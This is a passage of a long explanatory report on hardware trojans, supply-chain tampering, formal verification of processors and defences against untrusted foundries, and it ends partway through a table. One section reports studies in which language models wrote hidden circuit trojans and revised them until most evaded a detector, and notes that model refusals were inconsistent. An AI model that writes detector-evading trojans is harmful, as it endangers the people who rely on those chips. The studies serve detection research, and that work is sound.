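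The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip, in space that layouts normally leave empty. It slowed the chosen wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, while the processor's clock period was about 4,000 picoseconds. It used an estimated half a microwatt at most, compared with around 20 milliwatts for the processor. A digital version of the same trigger would have needed 91 standard circuit cells instead of as few as one.

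This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the team attacked a processor they had built, so they already knew where everything was. They argue that foundry staff could work this out from the layout, but they did not test this on someone else's chip. The OR1200 is also much simpler than a server processor.

### Real cases, from strongest evidence to weakest

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah members exploded, mostly in Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens and injured thousands. Reuters reported that the pagers' battery packs contained a thin sheet of plastic explosive, and that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners without finding anything suspicious. The attack did not depend on a hidden change to a chip's circuit. Israel's prime minister acknowledged the pager operation that November. A state can therefore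 sell its target thousands of altered devices through what look like ordinary suppliers.

The evidence for intercepted shipments is also strong. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 US National Security Agency (NSA) document that Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets, installed implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. Photographs show people opening a Cisco box. The document is the agency's own account of its methods, but it doesn't include the number of shipments affected. It describes changes to finished equipment, not to chips at a foundry.

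Counterfeit parts are common. Becker and colleagues cite VisionTech, a broker that US prosecutors charged in 2010 with selling fake chips, some of them meant for train brakes, fighter radar and missile control. In 2012 a US Senate committee reported about 1,800 suspected cases in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. The sellers were after money and often sold old chips with new labels. These cases show that counterfeit parts reach sensitive systems, but not that anyone used them for spying.

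In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a programmable chip made by Actel and sold for military and other uses. They had extracted a secret key that unlocked undocumented functions. Microsemi, which by then owned Actel, denied designing any way around the customer's security and said the functions were a factory test facility that was disabled in the chips it sold. The experiment is good evidence of hidden access, but not of malicious intent. Some early news stories blamed China, although the researchers had found no evidence that anyone inserted the functions during manufacture.

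Reuters reported in May 2025 that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Inverters convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid, so switching off many at once might cause blackouts. The report relied on two unnamed people and did not identify the manufacturers or the number of devices. Nobody has published a technical examination of the devices. They might be intended for spying or sabotage, but they could also be undocumented maintenance features.

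The US communications regulator, the FCC, later added foreign-made inverters to its list of national security threats (Touriño Jacobo, *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*, July 2026), then partly reversed the decision (Casper, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*, August 2026). Neither decision confirms the 2025 report, because a regulator can act on a risk without proof of an attack.

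According to *The Big Hack*, a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story based on 17 unnamed sources, Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards that reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security saw no reason to doubt them. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and published another in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. That counts against the story, because a company that found an added chip could photograph and keep it. The attack is possible, however. In 2019 the security researcher Monta Elkins took control of a Cisco firewall by adding a chip costing about $2.

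The accusation against Nvidia has the least evidence. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical findings. American lawmakers had proposed that exported AI chips be able to report their location, which may explain the suspicion, but the proposal doesn't show that the H20 could do so.

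### Why there is no confirmed foundry trojan

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice. There is still no publicly confirmed case of a foundry secretly adding one to a commercial chip.

Such trojans may be rare. An attacker needs help inside a foundry, has to act months before the chips reach anyone, and can't easily remove the trojan afterwards. A foundry caught helping could lose most of its customers.

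Hardware trojans may exist and remain secret. Few buyers look for them, and a thorough physical search usually destroys the chip. A trojan that nobody has triggered causes no damage that would prompt an investigation. An intelligence agency that found one might watch or copy it rather than announce it.

Suppose laboratories had fully examined 100 chip designs and would have recognised any trojan. If one design in ten contained a trojan, the chance of finding none would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If one in 10,000 did, the chance would be 99%. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence that trojans are not common, but it doesn't show whether they are rare or non-existent. Real searches can also miss trojans, as the dopant trojan shows.

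The best-supported explanation is that attackers have cheaper alternatives, because there is direct evidence that they use them. The NSA had more money and expertise than almost any other attacker, yet its documents describe staff opening shipped boxes. Most attackers have even easier options. This would also explain why foundry trojans are rare, if they are. But as with speculation attacks, this explanation is less reassuring once verified software removes some of the easier routes.

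### AI that writes trojans

Writing a convincing trojan used to require an engineer who understood the circuit. In *CITADEL* (2026), Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues had GPT-5 add trojans to the code of five designs, including an encryption circuit and a small processor. People chose the type of weakness and the signal to target. All the altered designs compiled, and the trojans went undetected in large random simulations but worked when triggered.

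Some of these triggers are not very rare. The published example in the encryption circuit fires when 16 bits have particular values, so about one random input in 65,536 should set it off. A million random encryptions would do so about 15 times, and a tester who compared every result with a correct AES program should notice.

In *TrojanGYM*, Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) let AI models revise their trojans after a detector caught them. Four models each attempted four kinds of trojan in four designs. On the first attempt, 12.5% evaded the detector. By the fourth, 36% had evaded it, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.75%.

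The study counts the remaining 64% as detected, which overstates how well the detector worked. In about 40% of all cases, the altered circuit did not compile or failed its normal tests, so the detector stopped only about a quarter. Of Opus 4.5's 16 trojans, 11 got past the detector, four did not work, and the detector stopped one. A better model would probably make fewer coding mistakes, and several better models have come out since.

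An older version of the detector caught none of 14 trojans from an earlier AI study. After Sreekumar and colleagues retrained it on thousands of AI-written examples, it caught seven of the 14, or six out of ten when they left out the hardest type.

Models sometimes refuse to write trojans, but their refusals are not a dependable defence. Sreekumar and colleagues used the older GPT-4 because, they said, GPT-5 would refuse to write a trojan. But Thangellamudi and colleagues obtained all of their trojans from GPT-5.

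### AI that finds them

Detectors can score very well on familiar examples. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to detect trojans in circuit code and reached an F1 score of 0.99. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most trojans and raises few false alarms. The score for identifying the individual lines involved was up to 0.93. But GPT-4.1 wrote all the trojans used in training and testing, so the detector may partly have learned patterns specific to that model's code.

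Trojan detectors' scores can drop sharply on new circuits. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a popular set of test circuits in which many files are the same design with different trojans. Their best detector scored 0.946 when versions of one design appeared in both training and test data, but 0.464 when every version of the tested design was kept out of training. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only five groups of designs, but the score fell in all five.

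In the harder test, this detector found 55% of the trojan gates and wrongly flagged 0.74% of the others. In a design with a million gates, 100 of them in a trojan, it would flag about 55 trojan gates and 7,400 harmless ones. An engineer would check more than 130 false alarms for each real one. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports that between 11% and 58% of alarms were correct, depending on the method, but its tests mixed gates at random.

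Looking at how gates work together may help find hardware trojans. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) found that trojans written into the design code leave stable patterns in the netlist. A detector can look for these patterns without needing a chip known to be clean.

All these detectors examine design files. They could help a company check a licensed block or a contractor's work, but they would miss the dopant trojan and A2 if a foundry added them, because neither would appear in the files.

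### Checking equipment on arrival

A buyer can do more about implants than about trojans. Buying from authorised distributors keeps out many counterfeits. Picking units at random from a shop's stock makes it hard for anyone to tamper in advance with the unit a particular customer will get.

The buyer can also open a sample of units and compare them with photographs or X-rays of a trusted one. If 59 randomly chosen units are all clean, the share of altered ones is below 5% with 95% confidence, provided the inspection would have revealed the change. Inspections can miss changes, as scanners did with the pagers. Sampling is also unlikely to catch an attacker who altered only one machine, so the most sensitive machines need individual inspection.

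Listening for radio signals can reveal an undocumented transmitter, but only while it is transmitting. It is safer to assume that the inspection missed something and to limit what an implant could do. A separate firewall from another manufacturer can block connections that a server or inverter doesn't need to make. This can stop many implants from receiving commands or sending out stolen data over the owner's network, but it doesn't stop an implant that shuts the machine down or one that has its own radio.

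## Proving the processor as well as the software

Inspection can find changes someone made to a machine, but not leaks caused by its original design, such as those Spectre exploits. A proof about the processor's design can rule out such leaks before manufacture. It can also establish much of what software proofs assume about the hardware, leaving only assumptions about memory and physics.

### From instructions to clock cycles to circuits

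The register-transfer level (RTL) is below the ISA and describes the circuit cycle by cycle. The logic gates below it compute each register's next value. A proof can connect these levels by refinement, the method used in seL4's proof, by showing that each level does only what the one above allows.

Proving that the gates match the RTL is fairly routine, because tools can compare the two one clock cycle at a time. It is harder to prove that the RTL matches the ISA, because a processor works on several instructions at once, starts some that it later discards, and finishes none on many clock cycles.

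Refinement alone also doesn't prevent a processor from leaking secrets. An ISA often doesn't specify after which instruction the processor must respond to an interrupt. Suppose a design responds immediately when a secret bit is 1 and one instruction later when it is 0. The ISA allows both, so the design still refines the ISA, but anyone who can time the response learns the bit.

### Noninterference and leakage contracts

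The missing property is noninterference, which requires two runs that differ only in their secrets to look the same to the observer. Its strength depends on what the observer can see, which might range from just the timing of network replies to every output signal on every clock cycle.

Few useful machines can keep every program from leaking secrets. With a cache, for example, a program's speed depends on which addresses it reads, and those may depend on a secret. Designers can instead write a leakage contract between hardware and software, which lists everything a program's execution may reveal. Under the usual contract for cryptographic code, an observer may learn which way each branch goes, which addresses the program uses, and the inputs to any instruction whose duration varies. Programmers must keep secrets out of everything on the list, and the hardware must reveal nothing else.

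Let *p* be the public data, *s* the secret, *L*(*p*, *s*) the events that the contract reveals and *O*(*p*, *s*) everything the observer sees. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every *p*,

*if L(p, s₁) = L(p, s₂) for all secrets s₁ and s₂, then O(p, s₁) = O(p, s₂) for all secrets s₁ and s₂.*

Lau (2026) proves, for a pipelined processor design, that a program that is safe according to the contract is also safe on the processor. Lau calls this property contractual noninterference in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, an MIT doctoral thesis.

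Software that relies on a contract is safe only if the hardware complies with it. Lau gives the example of HACL*, a verified cryptography library that assumes multiplication always takes the same time, which isn't true on some Arm and 32-bit x86 processors.

### A multiplier that finishes early

Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a designer can save time by returning that answer at once. Suppose a multiplier takes one cycle if either number is zero and four cycles otherwise. The contract reveals whether there is a zero and nothing more about the numbers. The last column of this table is for a flawed design that also saves time when a number is 1:

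| Multiplication | What the contract reveals | Cycles, sound design | Cycles, flawed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 × 9 | A zero | 1 | 1 |
| 5 × 9 | No zero | 4 | 4 |
| 6 × 7 | No zero | 4 | 4 |
| 1 × 9 | No zero | 4 | 2 |

The contract reveals the same thing about 1 × 9 as about 5 × 9, but the flawed design takes two cycles for the first and four for the second, so no rule based only on public information can predict both times. Lau proves a design secure by showing that such a rule exists for it. The contract doesn't specify the rule, so a designer can switch to a faster multiplier without rewriting the contract.

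Lau obtains the rule from a shadow copy of the multiplier that never receives the real numbers. The shadow multiplies zeros if the contract indicates a zero, and two fixed nonzero numbers otherwise. The proof shows that the real multiplier and the shadow finish on the same tick for all inputs. Since the shadow receives no secrets, the timing of both multipliers can't depend on any.

The designer must choose one rule that works for every secret, because a rule chosen separately for each secret could encode that secret. This requirement also rules out the design that leaks a bit through its response to interrupts.

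The programmer must still avoid leaks that the contract permits. For example, if a program multiplies a nonzero number by a secret bit, an early answer reveals that the bit is 0.

### Isolation modelled as separate machines

Leakage between programs that share a machine needs a different specification. For a method called MTIsolation, Lau and colleagues specified the ideal result, in which each program behaves as if it had its own computer, separated from the others by an air gap. Programs can communicate only through channels that the specification lists. When a core switches from one program to another, the model replaces the old computer with a new one, which receives only listed items such as the register contents.

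A design is secure if there are separate machines that together produce the same output as the shared one, on every tick and for any outside input. This rules out leaks through a shared cache, even though the specification doesn't list cache attacks, because separate machines have no shared cache and a design that leaks through one cannot match them. The same reasoning covers attacks nobody has discovered yet.

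The team built a prototype with two in-order RISC-V cores, each with a four-stage pipeline. A hardware monitor blocks requests for memory that belongs to another program. The cores take fixed turns using main memory, and a core's turn goes unused if it has nothing to request. This wastes some time, but it keeps each core's memory timing from revealing how busy the other is. When a core switches programs, the hardware clears or empties everything that could affect the next program. Lau calls this a purge.

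The proof only needs to show that sharing makes no difference, not that the cores compute correct results. Many design changes therefore don't affect it. Adding a better branch predictor took about a day and required no change to the specification or the hand-written proof. Adding caches took three to four weeks, spent mostly on new properties of the memory system.

Lau describes a flawed shortcut that this proof would catch but a short test would probably miss. Instead of clearing each cache line, the hardware could label lines with a counter and increase it at every switch, so that old lines no longer count as valid. But the counter eventually returns to an earlier value, after 256 switches if it has eight bits, and any lines left over from that long ago become valid again.

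Isolation has limits even in the model. Other programs can observe how long a program runs, and a program waiting for memory that another one holds can detect that the other is running. The time a purge takes can also depend on what the previous program did. Lau could require every purge to take the same time but warns that the delay may be unacceptable. The prototype also lets a program keep its core indefinitely.

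### Granite and the proof of a whole core

A program can leak its own secrets even on a machine it doesn't share, because an attacker can time its replies over a network. Granite, the thesis's other method, addresses this by proving that the processor computes what the ISA requires and that its timing reveals only what the contract allows.

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) applied it to a four-stage in-order core with branch prediction, exceptions, interrupts, and input and output. The core runs a representative part of the RISC-V instruction set. The observer sees the core's external signals on every tick. As with the multiplier, the proof uses a shadow, here of the whole core, with dummy data in place of secrets. When the real core computes whether to take a branch or which address to read, the contract gives the shadow only that fact.

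This rules out Spectre without explicitly mentioning it. The contract reveals events only for instructions that the program actually executes. If the core mispredicted and a discarded instruction used a secret in a way that affected timing, the shadow could not reproduce that timing, and the proof would fail.

The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof with the usual list of branches, addresses and multiplier inputs. When an interrupt arrives, the processor jumps to an address stored in a special register. What a program writes there can therefore affect what an observer sees, so the contract has to list those writes too. Earlier researchers had verified constant-time software for RISC-V without noticing this.

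In the last step, the team connected the hardware theorem to software. In about two days, they wrote and verified a program that checks whether RISC-V machine code is constant-time. They compiled an existing C version of the Salsa20 cipher with an ordinary compiler and checked the result in under a second. The combined theorem states that this code, on this processor, reveals nothing about the key or message through its cycle-by-cycle timing. The theorem doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, because the program checks the compiled code, or on the contract being correct, because any mistake there would have made one of the two proofs fail.

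The proof still relies on a model of the memory, on definitions of the external signals, and on Rocq, the program that checks it. About 200 lines of unverified code translate the design into SystemVerilog, a standard hardware language. Lau and colleagues didn't verify this translation because they found no suitable formal definition of SystemVerilog to check it against. They confirmed that standard tools could turn the result into a circuit for a programmable chip, but they didn't build and test a complete system.

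### What the proofs cost

The isolation prototype without caches has 2,410 lines of design code, a 280-line specification and about 13,000 lines of proof, or 5.4 lines of proof per line of design. The version with caches has 2,850 lines of design and 17,750 lines of proof, or 6.2 per line. Checking the larger proof by computer takes just under half an hour. The original seL4 proof needed about 24 lines per line of C, but this comparison makes hardware look easier to verify than it is, because the isolation proof doesn't show that the cores compute correctly.

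An automatic solver does part of the proof, and the team kept its tasks small by limiting each one to a single clock tick. Splitting the design into modules cut the longest task from six minutes to 95 seconds. Trusting the result also means trusting the solver and the translation that produces its input.

With Granite, adding branch predictors took less than a day. Interrupts were harder and required changes to the contract and the proof. The team also verified a simpler three-stage processor, which needed a very different proof but almost no change to the contract.

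Lau lists several limits:

- The designs use one clock, whereas most commercial chips use several.
- Granite covers a single core running a single thread, and programs can't modify their own code.
- The Granite core has no verified caches. The proof assumes that the memory's response time may depend on addresses but not on the stored data.
- Neither method proves that the processor ever finishes its work. A dead chip would satisfy the secrecy requirement.
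- Nobody has joined the two proofs, so there is no theorem yet for a secret-handling program on a shared machine.

The designs also do not aim for high speed.

### Time protection in seL4

Lau's group designed its own hardware, while the seL4 developers started from the kernel and worked out what it needs from a processor to provide time protection, its defence against timing leaks. The kernel has to partition all hardware state that programs share, or flush it when switching between them.

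Large caches can be partitioned by a method called cache colouring. A memory address determines which part of the cache can hold its data, so the kernel gives each program addresses that lead to different parts. Take a 1 MB cache in which each address has 16 possible places, with memory divided into 4 KB pages. It has

1 MB ÷ (16 × 4 KB) = 16 colours.

On a machine with 16 GB of memory, each colour comes with 1 GB. A program that needs 5 GB therefore has to take five sixteenths of the cache, even if it would run well with one sixteenth. Sison notes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, a summary of the current work, that colours also have fixed positions and equal sizes, which wastes memory.

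Colouring doesn't work for the small caches and predictors inside a core, so the kernel has to flush them. But the time a flush takes can also leak information. Suppose a cache has 512 lines and the processor needs 10 cycles to save each line that a program has changed. A flush then takes between 0 and 5,120 cycles, depending on how many lines the program changed. A hostile program could choose that number to send up to nine bits at every switch between programs, since log₂ 513 ≈ 9.

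The remedy is padding, which means the kernel always waits until the longest possible switching time has passed before it starts the next program. In this example, a 1 GHz processor that switches 1,000 times a second would spend at most 0.5% of its time on flushing and waiting.

Ordinary processors lack some of what this requires. In a 2019 thesis, Qian Ge tested an x86 platform and two Arm platforms and found no way to flush many of the structures inside their cores. Software could not switch off some of these structures either, so it could not close the channels they created. The x86 processor could flush its smallest cache only by flushing every larger one too, which is very slow. None of the platforms had a hardware command to wait until a set time, although waiting in software worked well in tests.

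Software can sometimes replace a missing flush by filling a cache with known data. Sison reports that the team found this infeasible to verify, because a proof would have to include each cache's exact rule for discarding data. Manufacturers are more likely to provide a flush command than to publish that rule.

The team works with ETH Zurich on Cheshire, a RISC-V platform that has the missing features. The fence.t instruction flushes all the state inside a core and then waits until a set time. A new shared cache has partitions of adjustable size that the kernel can flush separately.

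Nobody has yet proved that seL4 enforces time protection. The team has formalised the requirements in Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4, and is now building them into the kernel's existing proofs. The finished theorem will still assume that fence.t clears everything it should. This assumption is about a circuit and is similar to what Lau proved about the purge, so the two approaches could complement each other.

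There is also a gap above the kernel. A proof about an application relies on the seL4 manual's description of what each system call does. Sison points out that nobody had proved that the kernel's formal specification matches those descriptions. The match is hardest to prove for calls that wait for another program, since any number of unrelated events can happen before they return. Proofs for a few calls are almost complete.

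### Verifying one device at a time

A device that runs only one program needs a narrower proof. Knox, a 2022 system from MIT, verifies hardware security modules. Its specification lists the commands a module accepts and the answers it gives. The proof shows that the module's signals, including their timing, reveal nothing else.

Parfait, which Anish Athalye and colleagues published in 2024, extends this from the application down to the circuit. One of its verified modules signs certificates using 2,300 lines of software on a processor described in 13,500 lines of Verilog, another standard hardware language. The specification an auditor has to read is 40 lines long.

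Parfait can handle this much detail because the program is fixed. According to Lau, Parfait's tools can follow one program on a simple processor through millions of cycles. But the theorem covers only that program, whereas Granite's covers every program that passes the constant-time check.

### What the CHERI proofs establish

CHERI, the extension that attaches limits and permissions to pointers, protects instead against software bugs that read or write the wrong memory. These pointers are called capabilities. In *Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues proved that until arbitrary code hands control to another part of the system, it can't gain capabilities beyond those it can already reach.

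They proved this for the complete ISA of CHERI-MIPS, an early version of CHERI with about 180 instructions and a 7,000-line description. The proof had to cover every instruction because a mistake in one unrelated to capabilities could still break the protection. Scripts generated almost half of the proof's 33,000 lines, and a desktop computer checks all of them in 25 minutes. The proof took about three person-years, out of roughly 120 for the whole CHERI project.

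Nienhuis and colleagues proved security properties of the CHERI-MIPS instruction set architecture (ISA). Its designers had already reviewed it carefully, but the proof found six more bugs. One let older instructions write a byte beyond the permitted memory. Another, which let some loads read memory without permission, was also in the hardware design. The researchers didn't prove that the hardware implements the ISA, and their theorems don't cover timing or power use.

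In the Oxford master's thesis *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Rosemeyer (2025) worked at the RTL instead. CHERIoT-Ibex is a small 32-bit core for embedded devices, designed by lowRISC and Microsoft. Rosemeyer used a model checker, a tool that searches all the states a design can reach, to examine operating-system machine code running on the core's actual design. The analysis relied on *k*-induction, which shows that a property holds for the first *k* steps and that whenever it holds for *k* steps in a row, it also holds for the next.

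The proof is complete for the routine that unlocks protected pointers, and checking time grew roughly in proportion to program length. The work also found a bug that made the routine leak an unlocked pointer while handling an exception. The results are only partial for the code that switches between threads, which is the most privileged code in the system.

### Checking existing cores automatically

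Tools such as LeaVe, Contract Shadow Logic and UPEC (from Kunz and Stoffel's group) check ordinary Verilog against a leakage contract. They essentially compare two copies of a processor running the same program with different secrets and look for a difference in what an observer sees. They need far less hand-written proof than Granite.

Model checkers have difficulty with the number of states. A design with only 100 one-bit registers can have 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. Many of these differ in ways that don't matter. A hardware queue with eight slots can store a single item in any of them, so a model checker has to handle eight states that a human would consider one. Lau avoids this by describing the queue as a list.

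The tools also assume that the processor computes correct results, and they typically assume that no interrupts occur. A tool that ignores interrupts could not have found that Granite's contract was missing an interrupt clause. Still, the tools can find real leaks in processors that were not designed with proof in mind, including out-of-order ones.

| Project | Hardware | What the proof establishes | Size and effort |
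|---|---|---|---|
| MTIsolation | Two in-order RISC-V cores with caches | Programs can't observe or disturb one another | 2,850 lines of design, 17,750 of proof |
| Granite | One in-order RISC-V core, with memory only modelled | Correct results, and timing within the contract | Contract of about 700 lines; new branch predictors in under a day |
| Parfait | A small security module | One program reveals only its specified answers | 13,500 lines of Verilog, 2,300 of software |
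| CHERI-MIPS | ISA only | Code can't gain capabilities | 33,000 lines of proof, three person-years |
| CHERIoT-Ibex | One 32-bit core | One system routine doesn't leak protected pointers | One master's thesis |
| Contract checkers | Existing Verilog | Timing within a contract, if results are correct | Mostly automatic, but computing time grows steeply |

### The distance to a commercial processor

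All the completed RTL proofs in the table cover small cores. A server processor can have hundreds of instructions in progress at once and starts them in whatever order is fastest. It also has several levels of cache, many cores and more than a billion transistors.

Size is only part of the problem. Granite's proof has to identify the moment when an instruction is certain to complete, because only then may the contract reveal anything about it. This is simple in Lau's pipeline, where an instruction is certain to complete once it is next in line, it isn't the result of a wrong guess, and every older instruction has finished. In an out-of-order processor, the information needed to identify that moment is spread over many structures. Lau expects the same techniques to work but thinks the main obstacle is proving that such a processor computes correctly. Memory shared between cores is another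 obstacle, because the ISA itself then allows events to happen in many different orders.

Researchers have proposed ways to make out-of-order processors safe from Spectre, but Lau knows of no verified circuit for any of them. Informal arguments for such defences have failed before. Several designs hid the traces that discarded instructions leave in the cache, but other researchers later showed that those instructions could still delay older ones by competing for the same hardware.

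AI may make processors easier to verify by reducing the work needed to write long proofs. But Intel and AMD don't publish their processors' RTL, so customers still can't run a contract checker on it.

### Choosing what to buy

A buyer who needs to protect a few valuable keys or run a simple controller should prefer a small verified core, since signing a few messages a second doesn't require an out-of-order processor. Such a core is hard to find. Lau's cores are research prototypes, and CHERIoT-Ibex has commercial backing but proofs of only some properties. The buyer should ask for the theorem and check whether it covers timing and interrupts, what it assumes about memory, and whether it applies to the design that was manufactured.

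For databases, AI models and most other demanding work, a large core with partial proofs is the only realistic option. The proofs are still useful. An ISA-level theorem rules out mistakes that every chip following that ISA would inherit, and time protection reduces leaks as far as the processor's flush commands allow. But the buyer should assume that a large core has undiscovered leaks through speculative execution, and keep untrusted code away from important secrets.

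Separate machines physically provide the isolation that the air-gapped model describes. They are available now, though they leave hardware idle. Code that handles keys should still be constant-time, because isolation doesn't hide the timing of a program's replies.

Most organisations should probably use fast, unverified machines for general work and keep their keys on a small separate device. If verified cores become easy to buy, that device should be the first to use one.

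### Where circuit proofs stop

A proof about RTL assumes that every register stores the right bit in every clock cycle. The wrong voltage or temperature can make that assumption false, and then none of the theorems in this section apply to the chip until it recovers.

Rowhammer violates Granite's model of memory in the same way, because a read in the model always returns the last value written to that address. A more detailed model could allow for flipped bits, as the Lean proof about guard rows does.

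These proofs don't cover emissions either. Lau suggests estimating power use by counting the registers that hold a 1 on each tick and proving that the count doesn't depend on secrets. Most existing designs would fail and need changes, such as masking, which has its own proofs. Even a design that passed might leak through effects the count leaves out, such as glitches or coupling between wires.

A proof about RTL also does not cover manufacturing. Tools can check that the gates still match the verified design, but they cannot check what the foundry did with the layout. The foundry could alter a chip's dopants even if every step of the design has a proof.

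## Getting a trustworthy chip from a factory one does not trust

A company that has proved its processor design correct still has to send the layout to a foundry, which returns a sealed package. The company then needs evidence that the chip inside matches the design. It can choose a foundry it trusts, hide part of the design from the foundry, inspect the finished chips, or check every result they compute.

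### Accredited foundries

Under its Trusted Foundry programme, the US Department of Defense accredits chip makers that meet its security rules. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced that its factory in Malta, New York, had become a Category 1A Trusted Supplier. The company later said the factory has cost more than $16 billion since 2011. Janes reports that the company and the department have a third long-term supply agreement, after two ten-year ones.

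Chip generations are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm generation in 2018, so customers who need the fastest processors have to use another manufacturer. In 2024 the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make more advanced chips for defence.

Most countries have no such choice. Wahby, Howald and colleagues, in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), counted only five with top-end foundries. India's technology at the time was 800 nm. A circuit's area shrinks with the square of the transistor size and its energy use with the cube, so compared with a 14 nm chip, the product of the two is worse by a factor of about

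(800 ÷ 14)⁵ ≈ 600 million.

Accreditation covers a factory's people and procedures, but doesn't show that a particular chip is free of tampering. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that a single employee with access to the layout files, or someone who intercepted them on their way to the foundry, could alter a chip. They recommend authenticated files, strict access limits and a log of every change, whichever foundry a company uses.

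### Splitting the work between two foundries

A chip has transistors at the bottom and layers of wiring above them, with the finest wires in the lowest layers. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a simpler trusted foundry adds the rest. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, describe the aim as avoiding both the cost of an advanced trusted foundry and the risk of an untrusted one. The untrusted foundry doesn't know how the upper wires connect the gates, so it should have trouble finding a useful place for a trojan.

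Suppose the factory can see 20 outputs and 20 inputs but not the upper wires that connect them. There are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair them. But layout software puts connected gates close together to reduce power use and delay, and a proximity attack uses those distances to guess the connections. If distance narrows each output to two likely inputs, at most 2²⁰ pairings remain, or about a million. Rajendran and colleagues proposed a defence that swaps connection points between blocks, but their own attack still inferred about 87% of the missing connections. If the errors are independent, an attacker who needs three particular wires would get all three right about 66% of the time (0.87³).

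Later attacks looked for the set of connections that fit best overall. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues report in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* that one such attack, published in 2016, showed that most earlier schemes were highly vulnerable.

The company can hide more connections by splitting lower down, typically after the third wiring layer. But this costs more, because the trusted foundry has to make finer wires (Patnaik et al., 2018, *Concerted Wire Lifting*). The untrusted foundry also still makes every transistor, so splitting doesn't prevent it from changing the dopants.

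### Locking the circuit with a key

With logic locking, one foundry makes the whole chip but is not given a secret key that the chip needs to work properly. The designer adds gates that flip a signal if a key bit is wrong. After manufacture, someone the designer trusts loads the key into protected memory on the chip.

Take a tiny locked circuit with inputs *a* and *b* and a two-bit key:

output = (*a* ⊕ *k*₁) AND (*b* ⊕ *k*₂)

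The correct key is 00. An attacker who has the layout and a working chip sets both inputs to 1. The chip outputs 1, but each of the three wrong keys would give 0, so this one test reveals the key. In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik automated this attack with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the working chip, and the output rules out at least one key and often many more. This repeats until only equivalent keys remain.

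Designers responded with locks that let an attacker rule out only one key per query, so finding a 64-bit key might take 2⁶⁴ queries. But with these locks, a wrong key gives the wrong output for only about one input, so the circuit works almost normally without the right key and the lock barely hides its function.

The solver attack needs a working chip, which is easy to get if the product is on public sale but hard to get if the only customer is an army. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* combines logic locking with split manufacturing by running the key through wires that only the trusted foundry adds. The paper formally defines security and proves that the scheme meets the definition. The result depends on what the definition allows the attacker to do.

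Designers can also make trojans harder to add by changing the layout, for example by filling empty space. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) describes a contest in which four teams, totalling 23 chip designers, defended layouts against three attackers. It concludes that better defences are urgently needed.

### Electrical tests and known-good chips

The cheapest way to inspect a chip is to run it on many inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. This finds manufacturing defects and carelessly designed trojans but misses trojans with rare triggers.

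A trojan also adds a little delay and uses a little power, even while inactive. But trojan-free chips from the same production line differ in delay and power use too, and their delays can easily differ by more than the tiny amount the A2 trojan added. Wahby and colleagues cite work on trojans that exploit this variation to avoid detection.

Measurements from a chip known to be good make a better reference than a simulation, since they include the foundry's usual deviations from the design. To get them, a laboratory measures several chips and then takes them apart to confirm that they contain no trojans. If the laboratory misses a trojan that is in every chip, the reference measurements include the trojan's effects, and the remaining chips match them.

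Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical testing because it is cheap and harmless to the chip, but not as a replacement for physical inspection.

### What an electron microscope can find

A scanning electron microscope can show the structure of individual gates, but the laboratory has to remove material to expose them, which destroys the chip. It may also need thousands of images. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times for a chip 1.5 mm wide. At a high resolution, one image takes almost eight minutes. If each image covers a square 500 micrometres wide, the laboratory needs nine images and just over an hour. If each covers a square 20 micrometres wide, it needs 75 × 75 = 5,625 images and almost 31 days.

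*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of this method. The team had four chips from different generations and the layout of each. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one member altered the layouts instead (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*). The others then looked for places where chip and layout differed, without knowing what had been changed.

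The researchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible. A program divided images of that layer into standard cells, the ready-made gates that designers choose from a foundry's library. It compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the layout and checked for active cells where the layout had only filler. Each chip had ten changes, with four cells added and six replaced.

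| Generation | Cells checked | Changes found | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
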